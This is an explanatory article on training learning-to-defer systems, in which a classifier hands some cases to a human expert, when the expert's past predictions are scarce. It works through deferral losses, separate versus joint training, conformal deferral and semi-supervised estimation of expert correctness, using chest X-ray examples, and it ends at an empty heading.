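# Training deferral systems when expert predictions are scarce or costly

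## How a deferral system uses expert predictions in training

A deferral system combines a classifier, which assigns each case to one of several classes, with a rule that decides whether the classifier or a human expert answers each case. Typical settings are medical diagnosis, content moderation and bail hearings. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains such systems from examples. The standard methods need that expert's own answer on every training example to learn which cases the expert should handle. Collecting these answers uses up the expert time that the system is meant to save.

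Deferral grew out of rejection learning, which dates from the 1950s and lets a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the actual loss of whoever takes over the case, and called the result learning to defer. They proved that rejection learning is the special case in which that person has the same loss on every example. In their example, a melanoma detector performs badly on non-pigmented melanoma, so a rejection-learning classifier would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, this does harm, which a system can avoid only if it has some information about the doctor.

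### A classifier and a radiologist

*Who Should Predict?* (2023) introduces the problem with the example of a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The classifier $h$ computes a probability for each class from an X-ray $x$ and predicts the most probable class. The deferral rule $r$, which some papers call the rejector or the gating model, outputs 0 to keep the case with the classifier and 1 to send it to the radiologist, so exactly one of them makes the prediction. The alternative would be to show the radiologist the classifier's prediction as a second opinion, but *Who Should Predict?* cites earlier findings that people rely too much on such advice when it is wrong, and that the pair rarely does better than the human or the machine alone.

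Each training example consists of the X-ray $x$, the ground-truth label $y$ and the expert prediction $m$. The label is the answer taken as correct, while the prediction is one particular radiologist's answer and can be wrong. The label and the prediction usually come from different people. In medicine, a panel of radiologists often settles the ground truth, and its members are most likely not the ones who later work with the system (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023, *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*). The ground truth can also come from a majority vote or a laboratory test (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022, *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*). So a hospital can have a trustworthy $y$ for every image in a large collection and still have no $m$ for the radiologist on duty.

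The radiologist is also more than a noisier copy of the panel, because she may have the patient's medical records, which the classifier never receives. On some cases, those records let her outperform the best possible classifier that uses only the image.

### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the whole system by its expected number of errors per case, the 0-1 deferral loss:

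$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss on a case is 1 if whichever of the two handles it, the classifier or the radiologist, is wrong. The other's answer does not affect the loss.

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier in a finished system answers itself. System accuracy is the accuracy of all the final answers, whether they come from the classifier or the expert, and it equals $1 - L$. If the classifier answers 60% of cases and gets 95% of them right, and the radiologist gets 88% of the rest right, then system accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.88, or 92.2%. Accuracy should be read alongside coverage, since a system can reach a high accuracy by sending nearly every case to a good radiologist.

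The best deferral rule follows from looking at one X-ray at a time. Keeping the case carries an error probability of one minus the highest class probability. Deferring it carries an error probability of one minus the probability that the expert is correct. The smaller error wins, so the optimal rule is to defer exactly when

$$P(m=y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(y=k \mid x).$$

Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a 70% probability of pneumonia, that this probability is accurate, and that the radiologist is right on 85% of similar X-rays. The system should defer, because the radiologist has a 15% chance of error and the classifier has a 30% chance. If there is a penalty for using the radiologist's time, Mozannar and Sontag's framework adds it to her chance of error. In this example, deferring is still worthwhile as long as the penalty is equivalent to less than 0.15 errors.

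If the system instead estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 0.65, when it is really 0.85, the estimate falls below the classifier's 0.70. The system then leaves the case to the classifier, which doubles the chance of error from 0.15 to 0.30. Over a thousand such X-rays, the bad estimate alone causes about 150 extra wrong answers. An estimate of 0.75 would also be too low, but it would cause no extra errors because the system would still defer to the radiologist.

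A short record of an expert's predictions makes the harmful kind of mistake fairly likely. A radiologist whose true accuracy is 85% has about a 16% chance of getting three or fewer of five comparable X-rays right, which would put the system's estimate of that accuracy at 60% or lower. With twenty comparable X-rays, the chance of an estimate below 70% is about 2%.

The rule needs the radiologist's accuracy on comparable X-rays, not her overall accuracy. One of the simulated radiologists in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments is always right when the X-ray shows a support device, and right 70% of the time when it does not. (A patient with such a device probably has a medical history the radiologist knows.) Suppose half the images show a device and the classifier is right on 80% of each kind. The radiologist's overall accuracy is 85%, so a rule that uses only this average would defer every image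 and reach 85%. A rule that distinguishes the two kinds defers only the images with a device and reaches 90%, while the radiologist reads half as many images. The system needs expert predictions on both kinds of image to learn this distinction, and in practice nobody knows beforehand which kinds matter.

### The surrogate loss, term by term

Neural networks learn by making small adjustments that follow the slope of the loss. The 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no slope to follow. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag constructed one that much of the later work builds on.

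Their network has one output score for each of the $K$ classes, $g_1(x),\dots,g_K(x)$, and one additional score $g_\perp(x)$ for the option of deferring. The softmax function turns these $K+1$ scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{\exp g_k(x)}{\sum_{j \in \{1,\dots,K,\perp\}} \exp g_j(x)}$$

The surrogate loss on one training example is then

$$\ell = -\log s_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log s_\perp(x).$$

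The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It shrinks as the share of the true class grows, and it requires only $x$ and $y$. The second term has the same form but uses the share of the deferral option, and it is multiplied by the indicator. If the radiologist misread the X-ray, the second term is zero, so training on that example favors only the true class. Because the shares have a fixed sum, part of the true class's increase comes from the deferral option's share. If she read it correctly, training favors both the true class and the deferral option, but a larger share for one leaves less for the other. After training, the system defers whenever $g_\perp(x)$ is at least as high as the highest class score.

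It is not obvious that this competition ends in the right place, but a short calculation settles it. Averaged over everything that can happen for a given $x$, the loss puts weight $P(y=k\mid x)$ on the share of class $k$ and weight $P(m=y\mid x)$ on the share of deferral. A weighted sum of negative logarithms is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The class weights add up to 1 and the deferral weight comes on top, which gives

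$$s_k^* = \frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}, \qquad s_\perp^* = \frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}.$$

The shares all have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the expert's probability of being correct with the highest class probability, which is the optimal rule. For the X-ray above, the shares are 0.38 for pneumonia, 0.16 for no pneumonia and 0.46 for deferral, so the system defers. With the mistaken estimate of 0.65, they would be 0.42, 0.18 and 0.39, and the system would classify the X-ray itself.

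Statisticians call a surrogate with this property consistent. The guarantee applies only to the minimum over all possible functions with unlimited data, so a network of limited size trained on a finite sample can still learn a worse rule.

The expert prediction $m$ appears in the loss only inside the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}$. If an X-ray shows pneumonia, it makes no difference to training whether the radiologist called it fluid in the lungs or a healthy chest. Training therefore uses only one bit per example from the expert, which is 1 if she is correct and 0 if she is not. Mozannar and Sontag point out that when expert labels are scarce, a model that fills in the missing bits only has to predict whether the expert errs, which is a yes-or-no question however many classes the task has.

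Two simple ways of handling missing predictions both fail. Setting every missing indicator to 0 records the radiologist as wrong on every image she has not read. If she has read a random tenth of the images with 85% accuracy, her apparent accuracy over the whole set becomes 8.5%, and the trained system will hardly ever defer to her. Dropping the images she has not read removes this bias but also discards nine tenths of the ground-truth labels that the classifier could have learned from. This loss of labels is one reason some methods fit the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards (separate training) instead of fitting both together (joint training).

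### Why the requirement is costly

A ground-truth label can be used to train any system on the same image, but a record of one radiologist's correctness describes only that radiologist. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, shows how much the effort of obtaining the two can differ. Software labelled its more than 224,000 images automatically from the written radiology reports, but those reports can't supply the answers a newly hired radiologist would have given. She would have to read the images herself. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) quotes an average of fifty cases a day from a report on a misdiagnosis, and at that rate the whole collection would take her about 4,500 working days.

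Expert predictions also have to be collected again when the experts change. Charusaie and colleagues describe a pneumonia system that moves to a new hospital. The disease is the same, but the system has to learn the new radiologists' strengths and weaknesses before it can decide when to defer to them. Staff turnover causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning to Defer to a Population* that a conventional system has to be trained from scratch every time a doctor joins the department.

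With several experts the bill multiplies. The surrogate loss extends to $J$ experts by giving each one a deferral option of their own:

$$\ell = -\log s_y(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{1}\{m_j=y\}\,\log s_{\perp,j}(x)$$

Each example now needs $J$ correctness bits. For 10,000 X-rays and five radiologists that is 50,000 readings, and a sixth adds another 10,000. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, object that this contradicts the purpose of deferral, which is to limit the use of experts. In their setting an expert may also be a large language model that is expensive to run, and the number of predictions needed grows in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues add that when every expert must annotate every example, projects tend to end up with smaller training sets and fewer annotators, which can make the labels less diverse and more biased.

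Researchers also struggle to get expert predictions. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data because real decision records were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated the radiologist in their chest X-ray experiments with a random-number generator that had two accuracy settings. Much of the theory still assumes complete records. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) leaves unavailable expert predictions to future work, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) excludes missing annotations from its analysis.

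### Three patterns of scarcity

Work on limited expert predictions generally assumes, as in the standard setting, that every training case has a ground-truth label. This differs from ordinary active learning, where the ground-truth labels are missing and the learner chooses which ones to obtain. Here, the label budget limits how many expert predictions can be collected. Those predictions can be scarce in three ways.

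Sometimes the expert has labelled only a small part of the training data, as when a radiologist has read a few hundred X-rays out of many thousands. Hemmer et al. and Charusaie et al. both assume a small set of triples $(x, y, m)$, which include the expert's prediction $m$, and a large set of pairs $(x, y)$, which don't. The simplest version also assumes that the small set is a random sample, which would often be false of hospital logs. Once a deferral system is running, it can observe whether the radiologist is correct only on the cases it defers, so the logs don't show how she would have done on the rest. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes this restriction in its setting.

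**Divided labelling.** Several radiologists have each read a different part of the collection, as happens when a department shares out its work. An expert's missing rate is the share of training examples that lack that expert's prediction. Even a moderate missing rate rules out keeping only the complete examples. Nguyen and colleagues use a dataset with eight annotators, and if each skipped a random half of the images, only about one image in 256 would have all eight predictions. Nearly every image would still have at least one, so the difficulty is using the incomplete record without inventing the missing predictions.

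When a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in for a week, the system may have only a couple of dozen of her past readings, known as a context set. These are too few to reveal her strengths on their own, so the missing information has to come from other experts. Tailor and colleagues justify this by noting that radiologists go through similar training and certification, and they assume that the newcomer belongs to the same population as the experts who supplied the training data. That assumption fails if her errors follow a pattern that none of those experts shared. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) considers a harder version of the problem, in which the other experts have short records too. Fitting a separate model to each of them would then take a lot of computation and prevent pooling the little evidence available.

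## Fitting the classifier first and estimating only the expert

The classifier in a deferral system can learn from ground-truth labels alone, so training it separately saves expert time. This approach fits the classifier to every pair $(x, y)$, freezes it, and then learns the deferral rule from the few triples $(x, y, m)$ that include an expert prediction $m$. Charusaie and colleagues call this staged learning, and DeSalvo and colleagues call it the two-stage scenario.

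The drawback is that the classifier is trained without information about the expert. Joint training can sacrifice the classifier's accuracy on X-rays the radiologist reads well to improve it on those she misreads. Separate training minimises the classifier's average error over all X-rays, including those the system will later hand to her.

### What separate training can cost

This drawback disappears if the classifier is flexible enough. Charusaie and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier for the available inputs always belongs to some optimal pair of classifier and deferral rule. It already has the lowest achievable error on each X-ray, so information about the expert could not improve it. A simpler classifier has to fall short of that error on some X-rays, and which ones they are affects how well it works with the expert.

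Their Theorem 1 measures flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3. They can split three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. Let $d(H)$ be the VC dimension of the available classifiers and $d(R)$ that of the available deferral rules. For tasks with two classes, the theorem bounds the extra error $\Delta$ of separate training over joint training, given unlimited data and the least favourable combination of cases and expert:

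$$\frac{1}{d(H)+1} \;\leq\; \Delta \;\leq\; \frac{d(R)}{d(H)}$$

The lower bound means that, whatever classifiers and deferral rules a designer picks, some expert and some mix of cases will make separate training worse by at least $1/(d(H)+1)$. The proof constructs such a situation, and a small version of it uses a classifier that draws one straight line through a plot of two measurements from each X-ray. Patients with two low or two high values are healthy, and patients with one low and one high value have pneumonia. This gives four types of X-ray, each about a quarter of all cases. No line classifies all four types correctly, but for any three types, some line does.

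Suppose the radiologist reads three types correctly and always misreads the fourth, which is slightly rarer than the others. Separate training picks a line that misclassifies the rarest type. The radiologist misreads that type too, so deferring those cases doesn't help, and the system is wrong on about 25% of cases. Joint training picks a line that misclassifies a type she reads correctly, defers that type to her, and makes no errors. The gap in error rate is about $1/(3+1) = 0.25$.

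The upper bound is a weaker result because it holds for one specially constructed pair of function classes, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular pair of neural networks. For the constructed pair, if $d(H)$ is 1,000 and $d(R)$ is 10, separate training lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, while by the lower bound the worst-case loss is at least 0.1 points. If the deferral rule is as flexible as the classifier, the upper bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

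### What it gains when expert predictions are few

With limited data, separate training has an advantage that Theorem 1 leaves out. Let $n_l$ be the number of cases with an expert prediction and $n_u$ the usually much larger number without one. Joint training in its standard form can use only the $n_l$ complete cases. Proposition 1 of Charusaie and colleagues bounds how far each method ends up from the best achievable error. The main terms are

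$$\text{separate: } \mathfrak{R}_{n_u}(H) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(R) + \dots \qquad\quad \text{joint: } \mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(H) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(R) + \dots$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on $n$ examples. It shrinks as $n$ grows because chance patterns are harder to fit on a larger sample. The remaining terms are nearly the same for both methods. The extra ground-truth labels therefore reduce the classifier's term but not the deferral rule's.

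The paper uses a standard inequality, $\mathfrak{R}_n(H) \leq \sqrt{2\,d(H)\ln(en/d(H))/n}$, to bound the size of the term. For a classifier with a VC dimension of 100, the term is at most 0.81 with 1,000 examples and at most 0.17 with 50,000. These bounds are far too loose to predict a real error rate, but the formula shows that a simpler deferral rule could reduce the rule's own term. With 1,000 expert predictions, the bound on $\mathfrak{R}_{n_l}(R)$ is 0.81 for a rule with a VC dimension of 100 and 0.25 for one with a VC dimension of 5. A hospital with few expert predictions should therefore prefer a simple deferral rule, unless the radiologist's errors follow a pattern that a simple rule cannot represent.

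Separate training does not change how fast the need for expert predictions grows with the desired precision. For both methods it is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error, so halving the tolerance takes somewhat more than four times as many. (The same authors' querying algorithms, which choose the cases for the expert to label, improve on this under stronger assumptions.)

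Proposition 1 also assumes realizability, meaning that the best possible classifier is among the available ones. The example with the four types of X-ray violates this assumption because no straight line matches the best possible classifier. The theory favours separate training when the classifier is flexible enough, and joint training when it is too simple and expert predictions are plentiful. It doesn't settle which is better when the classifier is somewhat too simple and expert predictions are also scarce.

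### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Charusaie and colleagues tested separate and joint training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their synthetic expert is perfect on five classes and guesses at random on the other five, so it is right on 55% of images. For separate training, they fitted a classifier, then a second network that predicts whether the expert errs, and deferred whenever the expert seemed more likely to be right than the classifier. For joint training, they used a weighted version of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss and tuned the weight on held-out images.

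They first gave both methods expert predictions for all training images and varied the size of the classifier from one filter in each convolutional layer to a hundred. Joint training was more accurate, but its advantage shrank as the classifier grew. This agrees with the lower bound in Theorem 1. The experiment provides little evidence about the upper bound, because the deferral network was always about as large as the classifier or larger.

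They then kept the networks at full size and removed the expert predictions from a random part of the training set. Separate training did better when the images without an expert prediction outnumbered those with one, partly because its classifier had seen more ground-truth labels. They therefore added a third method, which pre-trains the joint network on the images without expert predictions before training it on the rest. Pre-training helped, but the method still did worse than separate training when there were few expert predictions.

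The result probably carries over to other settings with a strong classifier. The networks are modest by design, since larger ones classify nearly every CIFAR-10 image correctly and would have hidden the differences. The expert is less typical because its correctness depends only on the class of the image. That pattern is easy to learn from a small sample, whereas a real radiologist's errors would take the second network longer to learn.

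Joint training has a further problem when there are several experts. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the share of each class at the optimum is its probability divided by one plus the sum of the experts' chances of being correct. With five radiologists who are each right 85% of the time, a class with a probability of 0.7 gets a share of only 0.7/5.25, or about 0.13. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* shows that every additional correct expert also enlarges the training updates, and links this to earlier findings that redundant experts leave the classifier undertrained. The paper proposes a loss with one set of outputs for the classes and an independent output for each expert. If these outputs come from separate networks, developers can train the classifier first and the expert outputs afterwards.

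Freezing the classifier also simplifies the second step. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, point out that a deferral rule that takes the classifier's probabilities as input does not have to learn where the classifier is confident. The expert predictions are then needed only to estimate $P(m=y \mid x)$. Madras and colleagues included the classifier's probabilities as input in their system, though most later systems estimate expert correctness from $x$ alone.

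### Per-class accuracy from a few labels

After a single overall accuracy, the estimate that needs the fewest expert predictions is a table of the expert's accuracy on each class. Suppose a radiologist has read eighteen X-rays, six from each of three classes. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals for a proportion.

| Class | Correct out of six | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
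|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6 | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 5 | 83% | 36% to over 99% |
| Healthy | 3 | 50% | 12% to 88% |

The true class of a new X-ray is unknown when the system has to decide, so the rule averages the accuracies $a_k$ in the table, weighted by the classifier's probabilities:

$$P(m=y \mid x) \;\approx\; \sum_k P(y=k \mid x)\, a_k$$

If the classifier gives an X-ray 60% for pneumonia, 30% for fluid and 10% for healthy, the radiologist's estimated chance of being correct is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.90. The system defers because this is well above the classifier's 0.60. If all three true accuracies were at the bottom of their intervals, which is unlikely, the radiologist's chance would be 0.44 and deferring would be a mistake.

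A more common problem arises with an X-ray whose probabilities are 95%, 4% and 1%. The estimate is 0.99, so the system defers a case on which the classifier is almost certain, only because the radiologist happened to read all six out of six correctly. A common remedy is to add one imaginary correct reading and one imaginary wrong reading to each class. The three accuracies become 88%, 75% and 50%, the estimate falls to 0.87, and the classifier keeps the case. The first X-ray still goes to the radiologist, with an estimate of 0.80.

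Collecting more real readings narrows the intervals only slowly. With a hundred readings per class, or a thousand for ten classes, an accuracy of 85% is still uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction.

A confusion matrix is a more detailed table, which records how often the expert gives each answer for each true class. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, estimate one from small samples. Their system doesn't defer. A person labels every case, and the system merges that label with the classifier's probabilities by Bayes' rule:

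$$P(y=j \mid m=i,\, x) \;=\; \frac{\varphi_{ij}\, f_j(x)}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\, f_k(x)}$$

Here $\varphi_{ij}$ is the probability that the person answers $i$ when the true class is $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$ after correcting for overconfidence. The diagonal entries $\varphi_{kk}$ are the per-class accuracies $a_k$, so a deferral rule can use the same matrix.

With ten classes, the matrix has ninety free entries, far too many to estimate from a few labels alone. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from a prior that works like the imaginary readings above. It gives every class the same accuracy, equal to the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong answers. They report that as few as ten labelled images are enough to estimate the parameters well. In one comparison on CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for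 CIFAR-10 images, the classifier had an error rate of 6.1%, the human labels 4.6% and the combination 2.9%. A variant that describes the person by a single accuracy needed even less data but fitted less well.

Ten labels spread over ten classes give about one per class, so the prior still determines almost all of the matrix. The early gain therefore comes mostly from sensible assumptions about people in general. The experiments also drew each image's label at random from a pool of online workers, so "the human" is an average of many people. They don't test how many labels it takes to learn one radiologist's weaknesses.

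Correcting overconfidence also matters for deferral, because the optimal rule compares the classifier's highest probability with the expert's accuracy. The correction requires only ground-truth labels. For one network, using ten labelled images reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and using 5,000 images gave no greater reduction.

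### Deferring without training a deferral rule

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) omits the second training step. It combines a trained classifier with each expert's confusion matrix through conformal prediction, which turns the classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible classes.

Building the set uses a calibration sample of 1,000 images with ground-truth labels and needs no expert predictions. For each image, their simplest scoring method computes one minus the probability the classifier gave the true class. The developer chooses a miscoverage rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and finds the threshold below which 90% of these scores lie. If the threshold is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every class the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.2. Such sets include the true class in at least 90% of new cases on average, if those cases come from the same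 source as the calibration sample.

If the set contains a single class, the classifier answers, as it does for the X-ray with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. The X-ray with 60%, 30% and 10% has the set {pneumonia, fluid}, so the system defers it to the expert with the highest segregativity. Bary and colleagues define segregativity as an expert's accuracy on past cases where both the true class and the expert's answer lie in the set.

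Suppose three radiologists have each read twenty X-rays of every class. Radiologist A mixes up pneumonia and fluid in two of every twenty cases and recognises only half of the healthy patients. Radiologist B mixes them up in five of every twenty but recognises all healthy patients. Radiologist C never mixes up the two diseases, but she labels half of the patients who have either disease as healthy.

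| Radiologist | Overall accuracy | Segregativity for {pneumonia, fluid} | Accuracy on patients with either disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 83% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 67% | 100% | 50% |

The criterion works as intended between A and B, picking A, who is better at the distinction in question despite her lower overall accuracy. It fails when C is in the pool, because it drops every case in which C answered "healthy" and so leaves out her most frequent error. The system could avoid this by making the expert choose from the set, or by counting answers outside the set as wrong.

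The framework also departs from the optimal deferral rule because it defers whenever the set has several classes, without checking whether any expert is likely to beat the classifier on that case. The only control is $\alpha$, which is the same for all cases. The developers tune $\alpha$ and the scoring method on 700 further images that every expert has to label.

These 700 labels are a large share of what each expert must provide. On CIFAR-10, each expert also labels an assessment set of 800 images, eighty per class, for a total of 1,500. On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes, the assessment set has only 140 images, so 700 of the 840 labels per expert are for tuning.

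Bary and colleagues compared the conformal framework with two joint training methods for several experts, each with and without a pre-trained classifier. The joint methods used expert predictions for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and for 8,000 images of HAM10000. The results below compare the strongest of these methods with the conformal framework on ResNet-18, one of the three networks tested.

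| | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: share deferred | HAM10000: accuracy | HAM10000: share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Joint method, pre-trained | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Conformal framework | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

On HAM10000, the conformal framework saves expert time during training but uses more of it in operation, where it defers 24 more cases per hundred than the joint method. With nine experts, it needs about 64,000 fewer expert labels for training, so the extra deferrals would use up the saving after roughly 270,000 cases. The authors attribute the difference in deferrals to the classifiers, because the joint method trained its classifier for another fifty epochs, which made it four to five percentage points more accurate. A developer could give the conformal framework's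 classifier the same additional training without collecting more expert predictions.

The reported cut of up to 91.3% in expert annotation comes from a further test on CIFAR-10. The stronger joint method was trained on samples of 2,000 to 50,000 images to estimate how many it needs to reliably outperform the framework, which used 1,500 labels per expert. Without pre-training, the estimate was between 17,196 and 25,879 images, and the 91.3% comes from comparing 1,500 with the lower figure. With pre-training, the range began at 11,407, which makes the saving about 87%. This comparison is fairer because the framework also starts from a trained classifier.

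Both percentages are relative to a baseline that was not designed for scarce expert predictions. Bary and colleagues cite Hemmer and colleagues' semi-supervised method and Nguyen and colleagues' hidden-variable method, but they did not test the framework against either. The experts for HAM10000 are also synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. For CIFAR-10, human labels exist only for the test images, so Bary and colleagues generated the experts' training labels from confusion matrices. These labels depend only on an image's class, so the joint methods could not learn any finer pattern from them.

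### Differences within a class

A per-class table can be wrong however many labels are used to estimate it. For example, Mozannar and Sontag's simulated radiologist is more accurate on X-rays that show a support device. If devices are equally common among sick and healthy patients, the table lists her overall accuracy, 85%, for both classes, and the rule again defers every image instead of only those with a device.

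Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this for the method of Kerrigan and colleagues. The confusion matrix averages over all cases in a class, so the combined prediction loses what the person knows about how those cases differ. They also consider deferral rules that divide cases into groups and have estimates that are right on average within each group. Such a rule achieves the lowest possible error exactly when its groups separate the cases where the expert is better from those where the classifier is better. If a radiologist's accuracy on pneumonia varies between 85% and 100% and the classifier's is always 80%, one estimate of her accuracy for the whole class is enough. It is no longer enough if her accuracy falls below the classifier's on some of these cases.

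The weighted average above assumes that, within a class, the radiologist's accuracy does not depend on how the image looks to the classifier. But a blurred image is hard for both, and the system is likely to consider deferring such cases. Suppose a third of the pneumonia images are blurred, and she is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the blurred ones. The table gives only her average, 85%. If the classifier is right on 70% of the blurred images, the system will defer them to her, although the classifier is more accurate on them.

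Kerrigan and colleagues made a similar assumption and found the dependence to be fairly weak in their two datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues nevertheless found signs of it in one of the two, ImageNet-16H, which contains about 29,000 human classifications of distorted photographs. They varied how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy, and the best match never produced the best combined prediction. They attribute this to the formula counting the same evidence twice, since the person and the classifier look at the same image. On HAM10000, the best match did produce the best combined prediction when the simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

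Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes an expert is equally competent on all inputs within a class, and they mention dialect in hate-speech detection as a case where a learned rule could do better. They conclude from their results that such differences in competence may not matter much in practice, but their experiments are weak evidence for this because of how they generated the experts' training labels.

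To pick up differences within a class, the system needs an expertise predictor, which estimates from the image itself whether the expert will be correct. But if the radiologist's accuracy depends on medical records that the system never receives, two X-rays can look identical to the system while she is reliable on one and unreliable on the other. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the best available rule then uses her average accuracy over cases that look the same. This rule does worse than one with access to the records whenever those records would change whether the classifier or the radiologist should answer.

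## Predicting expert correctness from embeddings and unlabelled cases

A few dozen readings from a radiologist are far too few to train an image network that estimates when she will be correct. Hemmer and colleagues also use the ground-truth labels and the images she has not read, neither of which takes more of her time. Their method generates artificial expert predictions for the unread images, so a standard deferral algorithm can train on the whole collection. Ramgolam and colleagues later applied the idea to a population of experts.

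### Three steps to an artificial prediction

In step 1, Hemmer and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on every image $x$ and its ground-truth label $y$, then remove its final layer. The rest of the network converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because the network has learned from all the ground-truth labels, images with the same signs of disease tend to have similar embeddings.

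In step 2, they train the expertise predictor on the few images that have an expert prediction $m$. It learns to predict whether the expert is correct, $b = \mathbb{1}\{m=y\}$, rather than the expert's answer, because they assume the expert does not regularly mix up particular classes. The predictor is a single layer on top of the embedding. For the X-rays, they use a ResNet-18, whose embedding has 512 numbers, so the predictor has about a thousand weights, compared with about eleven million in the network below it.

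In step 3, they apply the predictor to every unread image and record an artificial expert prediction:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the predictor outputs “correct”} \\ \text{a random class other than } y & \text{if it outputs “incorrect”} \end{cases}$$

A dozen expert predictions are still too few to fit a thousand weights. When the embedding has more dimensions than there are labelled images, many different boundaries separate the images the expert read correctly from those she misread, and these boundaries give different outputs for the images she hasn't read. Step 2 therefore also trains on the unread images, using semi-supervised learning. Hemmer and colleagues tried two existing methods for this, FixMatch and CoMatch.

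### How FixMatch learns from unread images

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, start from the assumption that a model should give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. Their weak alteration flips half of the images horizontally and shifts them by up to 12.5%. The strong alteration applies random distortions, for example to contrast or sharpness, and blanks out a patch. Adapted to expert correctness, the loss is

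$$\ell = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i} H\big(b_i,\, f(w(x_i))\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\{\max q_j \geq \tau\}\; H\big(\hat q_j,\, f(s(x_j))\big)$$

Here $f$ is the embedding model followed by the expertise predictor, $w$ and $s$ are the weak and strong alterations, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the target. The first sum is the ordinary training loss over the $n_l$ images with an expert prediction. The second runs over the $n_u$ images the expert has not read. For each of these, $q_j = f(w(x_j))$ holds the predictor's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" on the weakly altered image, and $\hat q_j$ is the more probable outcome, called the pseudo-label. An image contributes to the second sum only if the higher probability reaches the threshold $\tau$, which Sohn and colleagues set at 0.95 in most of their experiments.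 The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unread images.

For example, a panel has labelled an X-ray as pneumonia, but the radiologist has never read it. The possible classes are pneumonia, fluid in the lungs and healthy. In step 1, the X-ray helps train the embedding like any other labelled image, and it ends up close to several pneumonia X-rays that she has read correctly. In step 2, the predictor gives the weakly altered X-ray a 97% probability of "correct", which is above the threshold, so "correct" becomes the pseudo-label. The strongly altered version gets only 80%. This adds a loss of $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, and training adjusts the predictor to raise that probability. If the first probability had been 90%, the X-ray would have added nothing in this round, although it could still pass the threshold later. In step 3, the finished predictor outputs "correct" for the original X-ray,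 so its artificial expert prediction is pneumonia. The indicator in Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss is then 1, and the X-ray counts in favour of deferring. If the predictor had output "incorrect", a coin toss would have chosen between fluid and healthy, and the indicator would have been 0.

Few unread images pass the threshold at the start of training, but more do as the predictor becomes confident. The resulting boundary tends to run through the sparse gaps between groups of similar images. Sohn and colleagues used this method to predict ordinary class labels and reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only four labelled images per class.

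### What CoMatch adds

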